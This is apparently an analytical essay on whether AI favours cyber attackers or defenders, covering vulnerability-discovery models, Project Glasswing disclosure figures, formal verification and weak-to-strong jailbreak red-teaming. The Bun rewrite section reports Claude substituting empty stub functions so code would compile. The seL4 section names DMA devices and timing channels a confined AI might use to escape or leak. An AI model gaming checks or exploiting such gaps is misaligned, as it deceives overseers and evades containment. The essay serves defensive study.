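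Owners can change their systems to block attacks. Those who couldn't replace Java at once could switch off the faulty part with a start-up option. Others can require a second proof of identity at login, divide up their networks or rewrite old code in a safer programming language. Such measures can block even an attack that uses a flaw nobody has found.

Firefox's source code is public, but Mozilla can test the browser before release, change it and send updates straight to users. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the browser in two weeks. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Mozilla then found and fixed 271 in a single version while testing Mythos Preview. Most software has no owner with that much control over testing, changes and updates.

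### Models of attack and defence

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, asked what happens when both sides search harder. Suppose a system has N vulnerabilities. The attacker's effort is A and the defender's is D, measured so that one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. The number of zero-days the attacker can expect, S, is

E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N.

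The number of zero-days the attacker has is the number of flaws it finds multiplied by the share of all flaws that the defender has missed. Suppose there are 100 flaws and both sides search with equal effort. The attacker has 9 zero-days when each side has found 10 flaws and 25 when each has found 50. The number then falls to 9 when each has found 90, and to none when each has found all 100. More searching therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later, because the two sides mostly find different flaws early on, but the defender eventually finds most of the flaws that the attacker does.

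The formula depends on three assumptions: the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, nobody adds new flaws during the search, and each unit of effort finds as many flaws as the last until none remain. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that relaxing these assumptions in reasonable ways did not change the basic pattern. They add that defenders reach the favourable outcome only if they find flaws faster than programmers introduce them.

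The model also treats a flaw as harmless once the defender finds it, because it is then no longer a zero-day. This ignores the delay between finding a flaw and installing the fix. If defenders close only a share c of the flaws they find, the attacker can use A × (N − cD) / N flaws, as long as neither side has found more than N. With 100 flaws and equal effort, if defenders close half of what they find, the attacker's total rises steadily to 50, when both sides have found everything. Whenever c is half or less, more searching by both sides helps the attacker. The long-run advantage for defence therefore depends on repair keeping up with discovery.

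In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, the defender has the advantage if both sides tend to find the same flaws, because the defender then closes the ones the attacker would have used. In 2019 the best evidence suggested that two searchers seldom found the same flaw. AI may have changed this. The OpenSSH developers have several times seen AI tools identify a security flaw that a different researcher later found independently, so they now release fixes more often instead of saving them up. According to VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, AISLE repaired a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, well before Anthropic reported it. Such overlap helps defenders who repair quickly, but it makes slow repairs more dangerous because an attacker is more likely to find the flaws that haven't been fixed yet.

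Lohn and Jackson instead modelled the rate at which a searcher finds new flaws as a power law, c·t^(−k), where t is the time spent searching, c here is the initial rate and k sets how quickly the rate falls. Earlier studies put k between two and four for fuzzers, and at about 0.4 for large groups of people working separately.

The total number of flaws a search can find is limited only if k is above one. Suppose a search is finding 100 flaws a day at the end of its first day. If k is 3, it will find about 50 more, almost all of them by day ten. If k is 0.4, it will find about 500 more by day ten and about 10,000 by day 1,000. Speeding up the first search lets developers find all the flaws it can find before release, whereas speeding up the second gives them a continuing stream of flaws to repair in software that people already use. Lohn and Jackson therefore favoured tools that search faster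 over tools that search more creatively, which they thought might do more harm than good.

The general models of 2026 look more like the creative kind, given that Mythos Preview found flaws that fuzzers and people had missed for decades. Whether they eventually help defenders depends on whether the supply of flaws runs out. Any program has a finite number of flaws, as Garfinkel and Dafoe assume, but this helps defenders little if finding them all would take decades. Neither model settles this. In a later review for CSET, Lohn collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, and concluded that the subject has too many parts for a single answer about AI.

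### What a few remaining flaws are worth

Suppose a system has 100 usable flaws, and an attacker has an independent 50 per cent chance of finding each one. If defenders fix 95 of them, the attacker still has about a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one of the remaining five (1 − 0.5⁵). The fixes reduce the number of flaws the attacker can expect to find from 50 to 2.5, but this does little to stop an attacker who needs only one.

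Layers of defence can help much more. Suppose the attacker has to break through a web server, then the operating system under it and then a separately guarded database. If each has one flaw left, and the attacker has a 50 per cent chance of finding each flaw, the chance of finding all three is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 per cent. Layers help this much only if each has very few flaws left. With five flaws in each, the chance of finding at least one in every layer is about 0.97³, or 91 per cent.

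The 12.5 per cent also assumes that the layers are independent. If all three rely on the same faulty library, one discovery may open all of them, and the chance returns to 50 per cent. The attacker's ability also links the layers, though less obviously. Suppose half of attackers are experts who find any given flaw with probability 0.9, and the other half are beginners who find it with probability 0.1. The average probability of finding a given flaw is still 0.5, but the average chance of getting through all three layers is (0.9³ + 0.1³) / 2, or about 37 per cent. For the experts alone, it is 73 per cent. A highly capable general system would presumably be like the experts at every layer, so a figure based on the average attacker would understate the danger from it.

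### Early access for defenders

In 2026, putting the proposal into practice means giving defenders the best tools first. These tools are among the newest general models, and people are protected by the defenders' head start and by limits on who may use the tools. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April with up to $100 million in usage credits for its partners. After a month, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic concluded that the bottleneck had shifted from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and patching them.

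For the open-source part of the project, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records that by 22 May 2026 Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to maintainers and knew of 97 patches. The November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

| Stage, all severities, 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
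| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without that review | 3,225 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12 per cent of the 5,087 flaws reported to them. Between May and November, Anthropic sent about 21 reports a day and maintainers patched about three. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to clear the remaining reports, even if no more arrived. Some of those reports will never lead to a patch, however, because they are wrong, duplicated or about harmless errors. The 12 per cent patched so far is far below the half that defenders need in the adjusted version of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, but it is only a snapshot, since maintainers have had little time to deal with the newest reports.

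Much of the delay comes before maintainers are told about a flaw. The outside firms had confirmed over 4,000 flaws that Anthropic had not passed on to maintainers. Some were already known, but Anthropic also says it lacks the capacity to report them all. Several maintainers had asked it in May to slow down its reporting. Anthropic said serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch, but that average leaves out the slow cases if it covers only flaws already patched. It also counts a flaw as patched once maintainers release the fix, even if hardly anyone has installed it.

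Critics have reported a much lower number. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, a separate public list of individual findings, only 15 more than in September. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) repeated that number. In September, the ledger had already shown fewer fixes than the dashboard, 202 compared with 421, and Anthropic had until then updated the ledger only in occasional batches. The ledger may be out of date, but nobody outside the company can check. Bruce Schneier had complained in May about having to take such figures on trust, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*.

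VulnCheck compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 candidates and gets under 1 per cent. That figure fairly measures the project's progress but not how maintainers respond, because they have never seen most of the candidates. VulnCheck's evidence about quality is more useful. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that Claude rated 91.5 per cent of a set of flaws high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3 per cent of the same set. Maintainers had also patched 18 of the published flaws before Anthropic reported them. The developers of curl, a program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from a newer Anthropic scanner that leaves more of the checking to maintainers. By November, VulnCheck knew of only two flaws credited to Anthropic that attackers had used.

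Companies repairing their own code have been faster. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product used the older Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, without needing outside volunteers or a disclosure process. This supports the idea in the proposal that a model weaker than the newest one can do much of the repair, at least where one organisation controls the code.

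In June, OpenAI's programme Daybreak turned from finding flaws to repairing them. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI expands 'Daybreak' cyber program*, the company acknowledged that reports alone protect nobody. Many of Daybreak's findings were still confidential at the time, according to National CIO Review's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak to Focus on Software Remediation*, so outsiders had little to check. In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) announced two levels of access for approved defenders and a new security model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. The company has also committed $1 billion in subsidised access over six months, open to applicants including local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers.

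### How long the head start lasts

A head start ends when attackers get similar tools without the restrictions. Open-weight models are the clearest route, since their users can remove the safeguards. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated how far these models were behind closed ones in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. It gave models 70 short security tasks, with five attempts at each, and longer attacks on simulated networks. GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on the short tasks, and one released almost seven months earlier on the simulated networks. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks and did worse on the networks. Overall, AISI estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

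By Lohn and Jackson's figure, half of the affected machines have a patch installed 100 days after its release. If the maintainer patches a flaw in two weeks, half of the machines are protected after 114 days, just under four months. If the maintainer takes the full 90 days that disclosure rules normally allow, this takes 190 days, or more than six months. The head start is therefore roughly long enough to protect half of the machines against a typical flaw. Neither total includes the time a finding waits for review, and the other half would still be exposed.

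The lag may have been longer for the largest recent jump in ability. Mythos Preview appeared in April, so a lag of 4 to 7 months would have put an open-weight equivalent between August and November. AISI warned that its estimate could not predict when one would appear. The Decoder reported that when AISI and its American counterpart later tested the open-weight model Kimi K3, it beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading US models on exploits. Kimi K3 also helped with attacks without refusing.

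A model's cost may matter as much as its ability. AISI calculated that one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model got less far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one run with Claude.

### Teaching AI to hack in defence

In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue that software has long been protected by a shortage of skilled attackers, who had to concentrate on valuable targets or use crude automatic attacks on everyone else. Failed attempts cost an AI agent's operator so little that the agent can try thousands of neglected systems and still make a profit if only a few attempts succeed. Safeguards in commercial models do not stop someone who runs an open-weight model. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that defenders need their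 own attacking AI to predict which flaws others will use.

They propose better tests covering every stage of an attack, and agents that learn by practice instead of following human-written workflows. Training suits the task because an exploit either works or fails, which gives a clear signal to learn from. The attacking agents would stay inside closely monitored cyber ranges, simulated networks for practising attack and defence. The agents' findings would go into patches, tests and separate defensive agents that developers could release safely.

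Zhuo and colleagues answer the objection that criminals may avoid unreliable AI by arguing that attackers have often adopted imperfect tools once they were cheap enough. They concede that good training data is scarce and that attacking agents will be hard to keep in responsible hands. In February they listed 28.9 per cent as the best result on CyberGym, which tests the ability to trigger known flaws in large programs. By June OpenAI was reporting 85.6 per cent for its restricted GPT-5.5-Cyber. The two results may come from different set-ups, but attacking ability no longer looks scarce.

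Such an agent could be most useful in helping maintainers decide which of several hundred reports to address first. It would do this by demonstrating the flaws inside a cyber range, and the same demonstrations could test whether the patches work. This would partly make up for weak tools that find a flaw but misjudge its importance.

The plan for separate defensive agents is less convincing, because an agent that can find flaws and explain their causes already has much of an attacker's skill. The plan also relies on a sandbox to contain a system trained to break into computers.

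## Proving software sound instead of searching it for flaws

A search for flaws can't show that none are left, and defenders must repair each flaw it finds before attackers exploit it. Formal verification avoids both problems for the kinds of flaw it covers. It uses a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, an exact statement of what the program must and must not do. The optimist in the 2012 LessWrong thread was counting on such proofs, and the strong form of the proposal depends on them.

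### One small proof

Suppose a server copies each message it receives into a buffer, a reserved piece of memory, with 96 bytes free. The message states its own length, n. The program rejects the message if n is greater than 96. Otherwise it copies the bytes one at a time into positions 0, 1, 2 and so on, up to n − 1. The specification is that, for every possible n, the program writes only to positions 0 to 95. The proof has three steps:

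1. Copying starts only after the check, so n is at most 96.
2. Every position the program writes to is less than n.
3. Every such position is therefore less than 96, so the last one it can reach is 95.

A separate program, the checker, confirms that each step follows from the code or from earlier steps. Step 2 is a loop invariant, a statement that stays true each time the program repeats an action. Finding the right invariants is much of the work in a real proof. The programming language Dafny automates part of the proving, but in complicated cases users still need to supply hints such as invariants (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023, *Provably safe systems*).

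Now suppose the programmer stores n as a 32-bit number but compares only its last 16 bits with 96. Sixteen bits can represent numbers up to 65,535, after which they start again at zero. A message with a stated length of 65,536 therefore passes the check as if its length were 0, and the program writes far past the end of the buffer. A tester could try every length from 0 to 65,535 and see the right result each time. But the proof fails at step 1 without anyone having to think of trying 65,536, because passing the check no longer means that n is at most 96.

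Even the correct version can leak secrets. If a message is labeled as 90 bytes long but contains only 10, the program copies those 10 and then the next 80 bytes in memory, which might include another user's password. The proof still holds, because the specification limits where the program writes but not where it reads. A rule limiting reads would prevent this, but somebody has to think of it. The proof also assumes that 96 bytes are free, that the compiler translates the code correctly and that the hardware runs it as designed.

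### Why the checker can be weaker than the prover

Finding a proof is hard because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, but the program that checks a proof can be very simple. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, that is only 300 lines long and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. People can read all of a program that short, and they don't need to understand the proof.

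The stronger system has to supply the evidence, so a checker, unlike the cheap models that searched the OpenBSD code, does not have to notice everything the stronger system might. Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI write "the code and proof, but not the proof-checker". They base this on proof-carrying code, which George Necula put forward in 1998. A program arrives with its own proof, and the receiving machine checks the proof before running the program.

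Mistakes also become safer. If nobody can find a proof for a sound program, the checker rejects the program, and its owner loses something useful but is no less secure.

An untrusted system that also wrote the specification could still cheat by choosing one that was easy to satisfy and left a gap, such as a rule about writing data but none about reading it. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want people to keep control of specifications, with AI helping them to spot omissions. The checker must also be sound, although this seems to be the smaller worry. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* describes a proof system built to keep the trusted code as small as possible, with a separate small tool that can recheck the result. It advises anyone worried about the proof to consider its assumptions first.

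### What the seL4 proof covers

The seL4 kernel controls access to memory and keeps programs apart. Its proof covers the C code. On some processors it also covers the compiled machine code, so users don't have to trust the compiler. According to the seL4 project, the proof rules out whole classes of programming error, including writes past the end of a buffer. Not every version of the kernel has every proof, so a buyer has to check which ones apply.

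The proof leaves out about 340 lines of ARM assembly code and about 1,200 lines that start the kernel. It assumes that this code is correct and that the hardware meets its specification. The part of the argument about the kernel's own use of memory depends on conditions that the developers identified by hand, and the machine does not check that their list is complete.

Two assumptions matter especially when seL4 is used as a sandbox for a capable AI. The proof assumes that devices that can write to memory without going through the processor, such as some network cards, are absent or behave properly. An AI that gained control of one might therefore overwrite the kernel without contradicting the theorem. The proof that secrets do not leak also omits timing, a side channel that a confined AI might use to send signals out. The list of assumptions is still an advantage, because engineers can see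 from it exactly which parts need other protection.

By Kleppmann's figures, the proof took about one person-year for every 435 lines. At that rate, the 7.5 million lines of the FreeBSD kernel would take about 17,000 person-years, and probably more, because FreeBSD's developers did not design it for verification and its parts interact in more ways. The work required has mostly confined full proofs to small, critical pieces of software. These pieces can still protect a larger system. For example, a verified kernel can stop an intruder who has taken over an unverified mail program from reaching another program.

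### Machine-written proofs

AI might greatly reduce the effort of proving software sound, because a proof search has a clear goal and a perfect test of success. Tegmark and Omohundro report that an OpenAI system proved 56.5 per cent of Metamath theorems in 2020 and that a Meta system proved 82.6 per cent in 2022. They expected language models to improve on this by splitting proofs into parts. With two choices at each step, a 40-step proof has 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, possible paths, while two 20-step proofs have about two million in total. This reduction depends on finding a good halfway point, which for a program often means the right invariant.

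Theorem-proving scores are only indirect evidence of how well AI can verify software. A theorem in a mathematical library has an exact statement, while a program usually lacks a specification. Programs also change with every release, and their proofs have to change with them. Kleppmann nevertheless predicted in 2025 that AI would make formal verification mainstream. The best measure of progress for the proposal would be how much human work is still needed when AI proves a working system as large as seL4 correct and keeps the proof valid as the system changes.

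As proofs become easier to produce, writing specifications becomes a larger share of the work. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, suggest using AI to criticise a draft specification and to generate cases in which two drafts give different answers. For the copying program, one such case would be a message with a stated length of 90 bytes that contains only 10, which one draft would allow and the other would not. A person could then choose between two concrete results without having to imagine every possible omission.

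Dalrymple and colleagues also describe how to train a fairly narrow AI to write the proofs. One model would translate statements from mathematics and computer science papers into formal language, and a second would try to prove them. Successes confirmed by the checker would become training data for both models. A bad translation may be easier to prove than the original statement, so a translation would count only if the resulting theorem is also useful for proving other things, as the original was. The proving model would interact only with the theorem prover and learn little about the world outside mathematics and computing.

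Dalrymple and colleagues argue that these limits would restrict the model's potential for seeking power, which is plausible. But people could still use the model to do harm, because a model that is good at proving programs safe is also good at finding their flaws. If it tried to prove the faulty copying program safe, it would get stuck at step 1 and might well identify 65,536 as the reason.

### Moving Bun to a memory-safe language

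Using a memory-safe programming language takes much less work but offers a weaker guarantee. In Rust, the compiler rejects ordinary code that might use a piece of memory after releasing it. The finished program also stops if it is about to write past the end of a buffer. If the image library from the earlier example were written in Rust, a file with a false picture size would crash it, but an attacker could not use the file to run code. Privacy leaks would still be possible.

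Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, expected AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, but thought that measures including software designed to be secure from the start could eventually reverse this. The difficulty was always existing code, which took years to rewrite. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes converting Bun, a widely used toolkit for running JavaScript programs, from Zig to Rust in 11 days. Bun had 535,496 lines of code in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory largely by hand. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought it in December 2025. He used an early version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, so this is evidence about a very capable general model under supervision rather than a weak one.

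Bun's developers were already running fuzzers around the clock and testing every change with AddressSanitizer. They kept having to fix memory errors anyway, so Sumner wanted a language that would prevent them.

Sumner first worked out translation rules with the model and tried them on three files. Then as many as 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy translated a file, and at least two others, which couldn't see the first copy's reasoning, were told to look for reasons the translation was wrong. Once all 1,448 files were translated, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the copies then worked through. Bun's tests were written in a separate language, so they also ran on the new version, with nearly 1.4 million individual checks on Linux. Sumner merged the new code once all the tests passed on every platform.

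The rewrite would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or about 31 cents a line. Sumner thinks three engineers would have taken about a year to do it by hand. A full proof at seL4's rate would have taken more than 1,200 person-years. At 31 cents a line, rewriting the FreeBSD kernel would cost roughly $2.3 million, but a kernel controls hardware directly and may lack tests as thorough as Bun's.

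At one point, when the task was to get all the code to compile, Claude began replacing faulty functions with empty stand-ins. The stand-ins compiled but didn't do what the functions were meant to do, much as a program can satisfy a poor specification without doing what its designers intended. The tests and reviewers made it harder for such shortcuts to go unnoticed.

The rewrite also introduced 19 known faults, all since repaired. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. For example, one line updated a list inside a check that Rust removes from released versions, so the update stopped happening for users. The translation also preserved an indexing error from the old code, and a separate porting mistake made it easier to trigger. As guaranteed, Rust stopped the program instead of letting it write past the end of a list, though the stop could still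 disrupt users.

About 4 per cent of the new code is in sections marked "unsafe", where the compiler cannot enforce all its rules, mostly because Bun still depends on libraries in C and C++, including the engine that runs the JavaScript. Bun is therefore safer than before, but its memory safety is not fully guaranteed. These results come mainly from Sumner's account, which was published by the company that sells the model. An outside check by Willison (2026) supports part of that account. He found the names of 563 Rust files inside his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which runs on Bun.

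Dalrymple and colleagues propose a stronger kind of translation, which includes a proof that the old and new programs behave alike. Such a proof could have caught faults like the missing update. But a new program that behaves identically would also keep the old one's flaws, including the indexing error, so their specification separately requires the new code to be free of certain kinds of vulnerability. In a more ambitious version, AI would infer what an old program was meant to do and write a verified replacement. It would then have to distinguish intended behaviour from accidental behaviour. For example, Bun's old code ignored a stray byte at the end of certain text files, while the first Rust version stopped the whole program. The developers decided that ignoring the byte was right, but an AI could not have proved that from the old code.

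### From safe programs to safe AI

Steve Omohundro's plan applies verification to AI itself. Developers would first build limited systems with proofs of safety, then use them to design less limited ones and prove those safe, and so on. Like proof-carrying code, the plan is appealing because people would only have to trust each new system's proof, not its judgement. Tegmark and Omohundro trace their joint proposal partly to a paper Omohundro published in 2013.

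The specification is again the weak point. A more capable system can do more things, so its specification probably needs new rules at each step. If each new specification had an independent 1 per cent chance of containing a serious gap, the chance of at least one such gap over ten steps would be nearly 10 per cent. Keeping the original specification would avoid new gaps, but any existing gap would carry over to every later system.

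In Tegmark and Omohundro's version, AI discovers useful algorithms, and other tools turn them into ordinary code with proofs. Secure hardware then runs only code with a proof that it meets society's rules. The systems in use would generally not be neural networks, whose workings are too messy to verify easily. They hope researchers can extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. They admit that an AI able to explain all of its own knowledge might already have to be a general AI, by which point it could be too late. As an alternative, they suggest having a second AI study the first one from outside.

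"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" argues that general AI can be controlled only through systems that are proven safe. A computer has a finite number of states, so any safety property that always holds has a proof. If a property has no proof, it can be violated, and a sufficiently capable AI may find out how. This is a good reason to want proofs, but the argument ignores how long they can be. The shortest proof of a true property may be too long for anyone to find, so failing to find one does not show that a system is unsafe.

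*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, whose 17 authors include Dalrymple, Tegmark, Omohundro, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, allows for more kinds of guarantee. It proposes combining a specification of acceptable effects, a world model that predicts the effects of an AI's actions, and a verifier that shows those effects meet the specification or puts an upper bound on the probability that they don't. The AI can remain a neural network that nobody understands, as long as the verifier approves its outputs before they take effect. The paper ranks verifiers from 0 to 10, with ordinary testing near the bottom and automated red-teaming in the middle. Strong guarantees begin at level 8, where the verifier can at least calculate how much of the system it has not yet covered.

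### Hardware and physical harm

A proof about software assumes that the hardware behaves as modelled, but real hardware sometimes does not. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the hardware. In Rowhammer, for example, repeatedly reading one row of memory can change data in a neighbouring row, without any instruction to write there. Dalrymple and colleagues propose extending the proofs to the hardware, using processors and sensors that have proofs based on physics and that erase their secret keys if someone tampers with them. Tegmark and Omohundro list much of this hardware among the unsolved problems.

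*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel on a more basic concern, that such a proof might become irrelevant the next time our understanding of physics changes. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current theories are reliable under ordinary conditions and that a specification can require the system to stay within those conditions. This seems adequate for computer security, where faulty chips are a much more immediate problem than new physics.

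Andrew Dickson makes the most detailed criticism in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and that nobody has a comparable proof about any machine operating in the physical world. Engineers who verified software for the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021 could prove that the software would not fail because of its own bugs, but not that the landing would succeed. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would lower the failure rate from about 50 to 40 per cent.

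Specifying harm is harder still. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a DNA synthesiser with a proven limit on the danger of what it makes. Dickson replies that predicting the effect of a new virus would require accurately simulating a human body, with some 36 trillion cells, over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. One commenter on his essay objected that the real proposals were narrower, such as a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. That is much more feasible, because a machine can compare a sequence with a list, but it would not stop a pathogen missing from the list.

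Dickson also points out that a customer cannot easily tell whether the machine in front of them is the one described in the proof. If the customer is using a chatbot on a distant server, they cannot inspect the machine at all. To check, outsiders would need continuing access to the hardware and code, which AI companies might refuse and which would create its own security risks.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model's chance of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a guarantee over n steps holds with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With one step a day and ε at one in 10,000, this lower bound falls to about 69 per cent after ten years, which is rather low for preventing a catastrophe. They also argue that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would show that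 accurate models of the world are possible. This argument is weaker, because the defender's model must cover every plan an attacker might choose, while the attacker's model only has to be good enough for one plan to work.

These objections apply much less to verified software than to verified AI. A proof that a server never writes outside its buffer holds no matter who sends the message, but proving that an AI will never damage any server would require a model of every server it could reach, including flaws that nobody has found. Dickson himself recommends continued work on verifying code, since AI may soon run power plants and water treatment works. Zac Hatfield-Dodds takes a similar view in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He broadly supports using AI to build verified software, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety, and he thinks that specialised verified tools could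 not compete with general AI.

Computer security at least has many rules that people can state exactly. Tegmark and Omohundro think it is quite easy to specify, for example, that nobody can enter a computer without valid credentials. Developers can also design new software to make it easy to prove that the software follows such rules, which they could not do for a virus or a human body. But a computer could follow the credentials rule and still let in an intruder who got the password from an employee.

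## How far a weaker model can red-team a stronger one

Nobody has a proof that covers everything a general AI might do, so developers learn about its behaviour mostly by testing it. The proposal's third premise is that weaker tools can test a stronger system well enough to expose its dangers before release.

The best measurements concern jailbreaks, which are ways to make a model do something its developers trained it to refuse. Jailbreaks matter here because they could let a person use a general AI to attack a target. Hidden goals and deception are harder to test for, and developers look for them in separate alignment audits.

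### Six hundred pairings

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) used 22 open-weight models to attack 29 target models, in more than 600 pairings. The targets included closed models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Models with safety training usually refuse to red-team, so the researchers first removed the attacking models' safeguards.

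Each tester received a description of a forbidden behaviour and tried to talk the target into it. The tester could read the target's replies but had no access to the target's internal workings. The researchers used four published methods that imitate human testers, and 50 behaviours from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. A tester had up to 25 attempts at each behaviour, and a separate model judged every reply afterwards. The success rate is the share of the 50 behaviours that the tester elicited at least once, using whichever method worked best for that pair of tester and target.

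Testers' average success rose almost linearly with their general ability. More capable targets were harder to jailbreak, and success dropped quickly once the target was more capable than the best tester. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that capable models are better at following safety rules and at working out what a user really wants.

A tester's success also correlated more strongly with its exam scores in subjects such as psychology and philosophy than with its scores in science and engineering, so this kind of testing seems to depend partly on persuasion. A model trained only on program code might therefore be good at finding the flaw in an image library but poor at red-teaming a general AI.

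### The capability gap

To measure general ability, Panfilov and colleagues used MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from law to physics. A model's score is the share of questions it answers correctly. They converted the scores with the logit function, logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), which is zero at 50 per cent and stretches the scale near 0 and 100 per cent. On this scale, a rise from 0.89 to 0.99 is almost five times as large as a rise from 0.20 to 0.30. The capability gap is

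d = logit(tester's score) − logit(target's score),

and the median trend across targets is

logit(success) = 1.5d + 0.7.

The paper's text gives the constant as −0.7, but the formula in one of its graphs subtracts −0.7, which adds 0.7. The appendix also supports a positive constant, since 19 of its 27 fits for individual targets have one, and the large negative constants belong to models known to be hard to jailbreak. If the constant were negative, a tester as capable as its target would succeed a third of the time instead of two thirds.

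Suppose the tester scores 0.62 and the target 0.85. Their logits are 0.490 and 1.735, so d is −1.245 and logit(success) is about −1.17. Converting back gives a success probability of 1 / (1 + e^1.17), or about 24 per cent.

| Tester's score | Target's score | d | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 0.62 | 0 | 67% |
| 0.80 | 0.85 | −0.35 | 54% |
| 0.62 | 0.85 | −1.25 | 24% |
| 0.85 | 0.62 | 1.25 | 93% |

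The second row is the most encouraging for the proposal because a predecessor only slightly less capable than its successor loses rather little. Developers therefore have good reason to test each model with the one just before it. But no tester in the study scored above 0.62, so the rows with stronger testers are extrapolations.

Success also varies widely between targets, which the median does not show. At a gap of −1.245, the separate fits in the appendix predict about 53 per cent success against Qwen2.5-32B, 37 per cent against o3 and less than 1 per cent against Llama-2-7B. Panfilov and colleagues left four early Llama models out of the median because these were much more robust than their ability would suggest. They attribute this robustness to heavy safety training, which later Llama models did not match. How a developer trains a model can evidently matter more than the size of the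 gap.

The formula is also least reliable for the targets that matter most, accounting for 82 per cent of the variation in success against Qwen2.5-32B but only 29 per cent against o3 and 31 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. An exam is a crude measure of ability, and near the top of the scale a few badly written questions can noticeably change the measured gap. The general pattern is better supported than the exact numbers. When the researchers repeated one of the methods on a second set of harmful requests, success rates were higher but still rose with the tester's ability.

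Panfilov and colleagues used the same trend to forecast how effective human red-teamers would be. They assumed a human tester would score 0.898 on the exam and predicted that people would become steadily less effective as models passed that score. The forecast assumes that current attack methods remain typical.

### What a clean report is worth

Suppose developers think there is a 50 per cent chance that a new model has a certain dangerous flaw. A weaker model tests it and finds nothing. If p is the initial probability of a flaw and s is the chance that the tester would find it, the probability that the flaw exists despite the clean report is

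p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p).

Suppose a system has a 50 per cent chance of containing a particular flaw, and a tester that never reports a flaw that isn't there finds nothing. If the tester would find the flaw 5 per cent of the time when it is present, its clean report lowers the probability only to about 49 per cent, so the report is almost worthless. If it would find the flaw 80 per cent of the time, a clean report lowers the probability to about 17 per cent.

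The success rates from the jailbreak study should not be used as s. Suppose a tester elicits 10 of 50 behaviours from each of two targets. If nobody could elicit any others from the first target, the tester has found everything there. If all 50 are possible on the second, it has missed 40. Its success rate is 20 per cent on both targets, but its detection rate is 100 per cent on the first and 20 per cent on the second. Low success against a highly capable model may therefore mean that the model is robust, that the tester is weak, or both.

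Comparing testers on the same target partly separates the two explanations. On the median trend, a tester that scores 0.62 elicits 24 per cent of the behaviours from a target that scores 0.85, while a tester as capable as the target would elicit 67 per cent. At least 67 per cent of the behaviours can therefore be elicited, and the weaker tester finds at most about 36 per cent of those (24/67). At that rate, a clean report would lower a 50 per cent suspicion to no less than 39 per cent. This estimate relies on the extrapolated part of the trend and assumes that all the behaviours are equally hard to find.

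*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) treats red-teaming as estimating a quantity, which testers have to define by describing the threat they have in mind. For instance, a success rate over 25 attempts measures the threat from an attacker who can keep trying, so it can't fairly be compared with a rate from single attempts.

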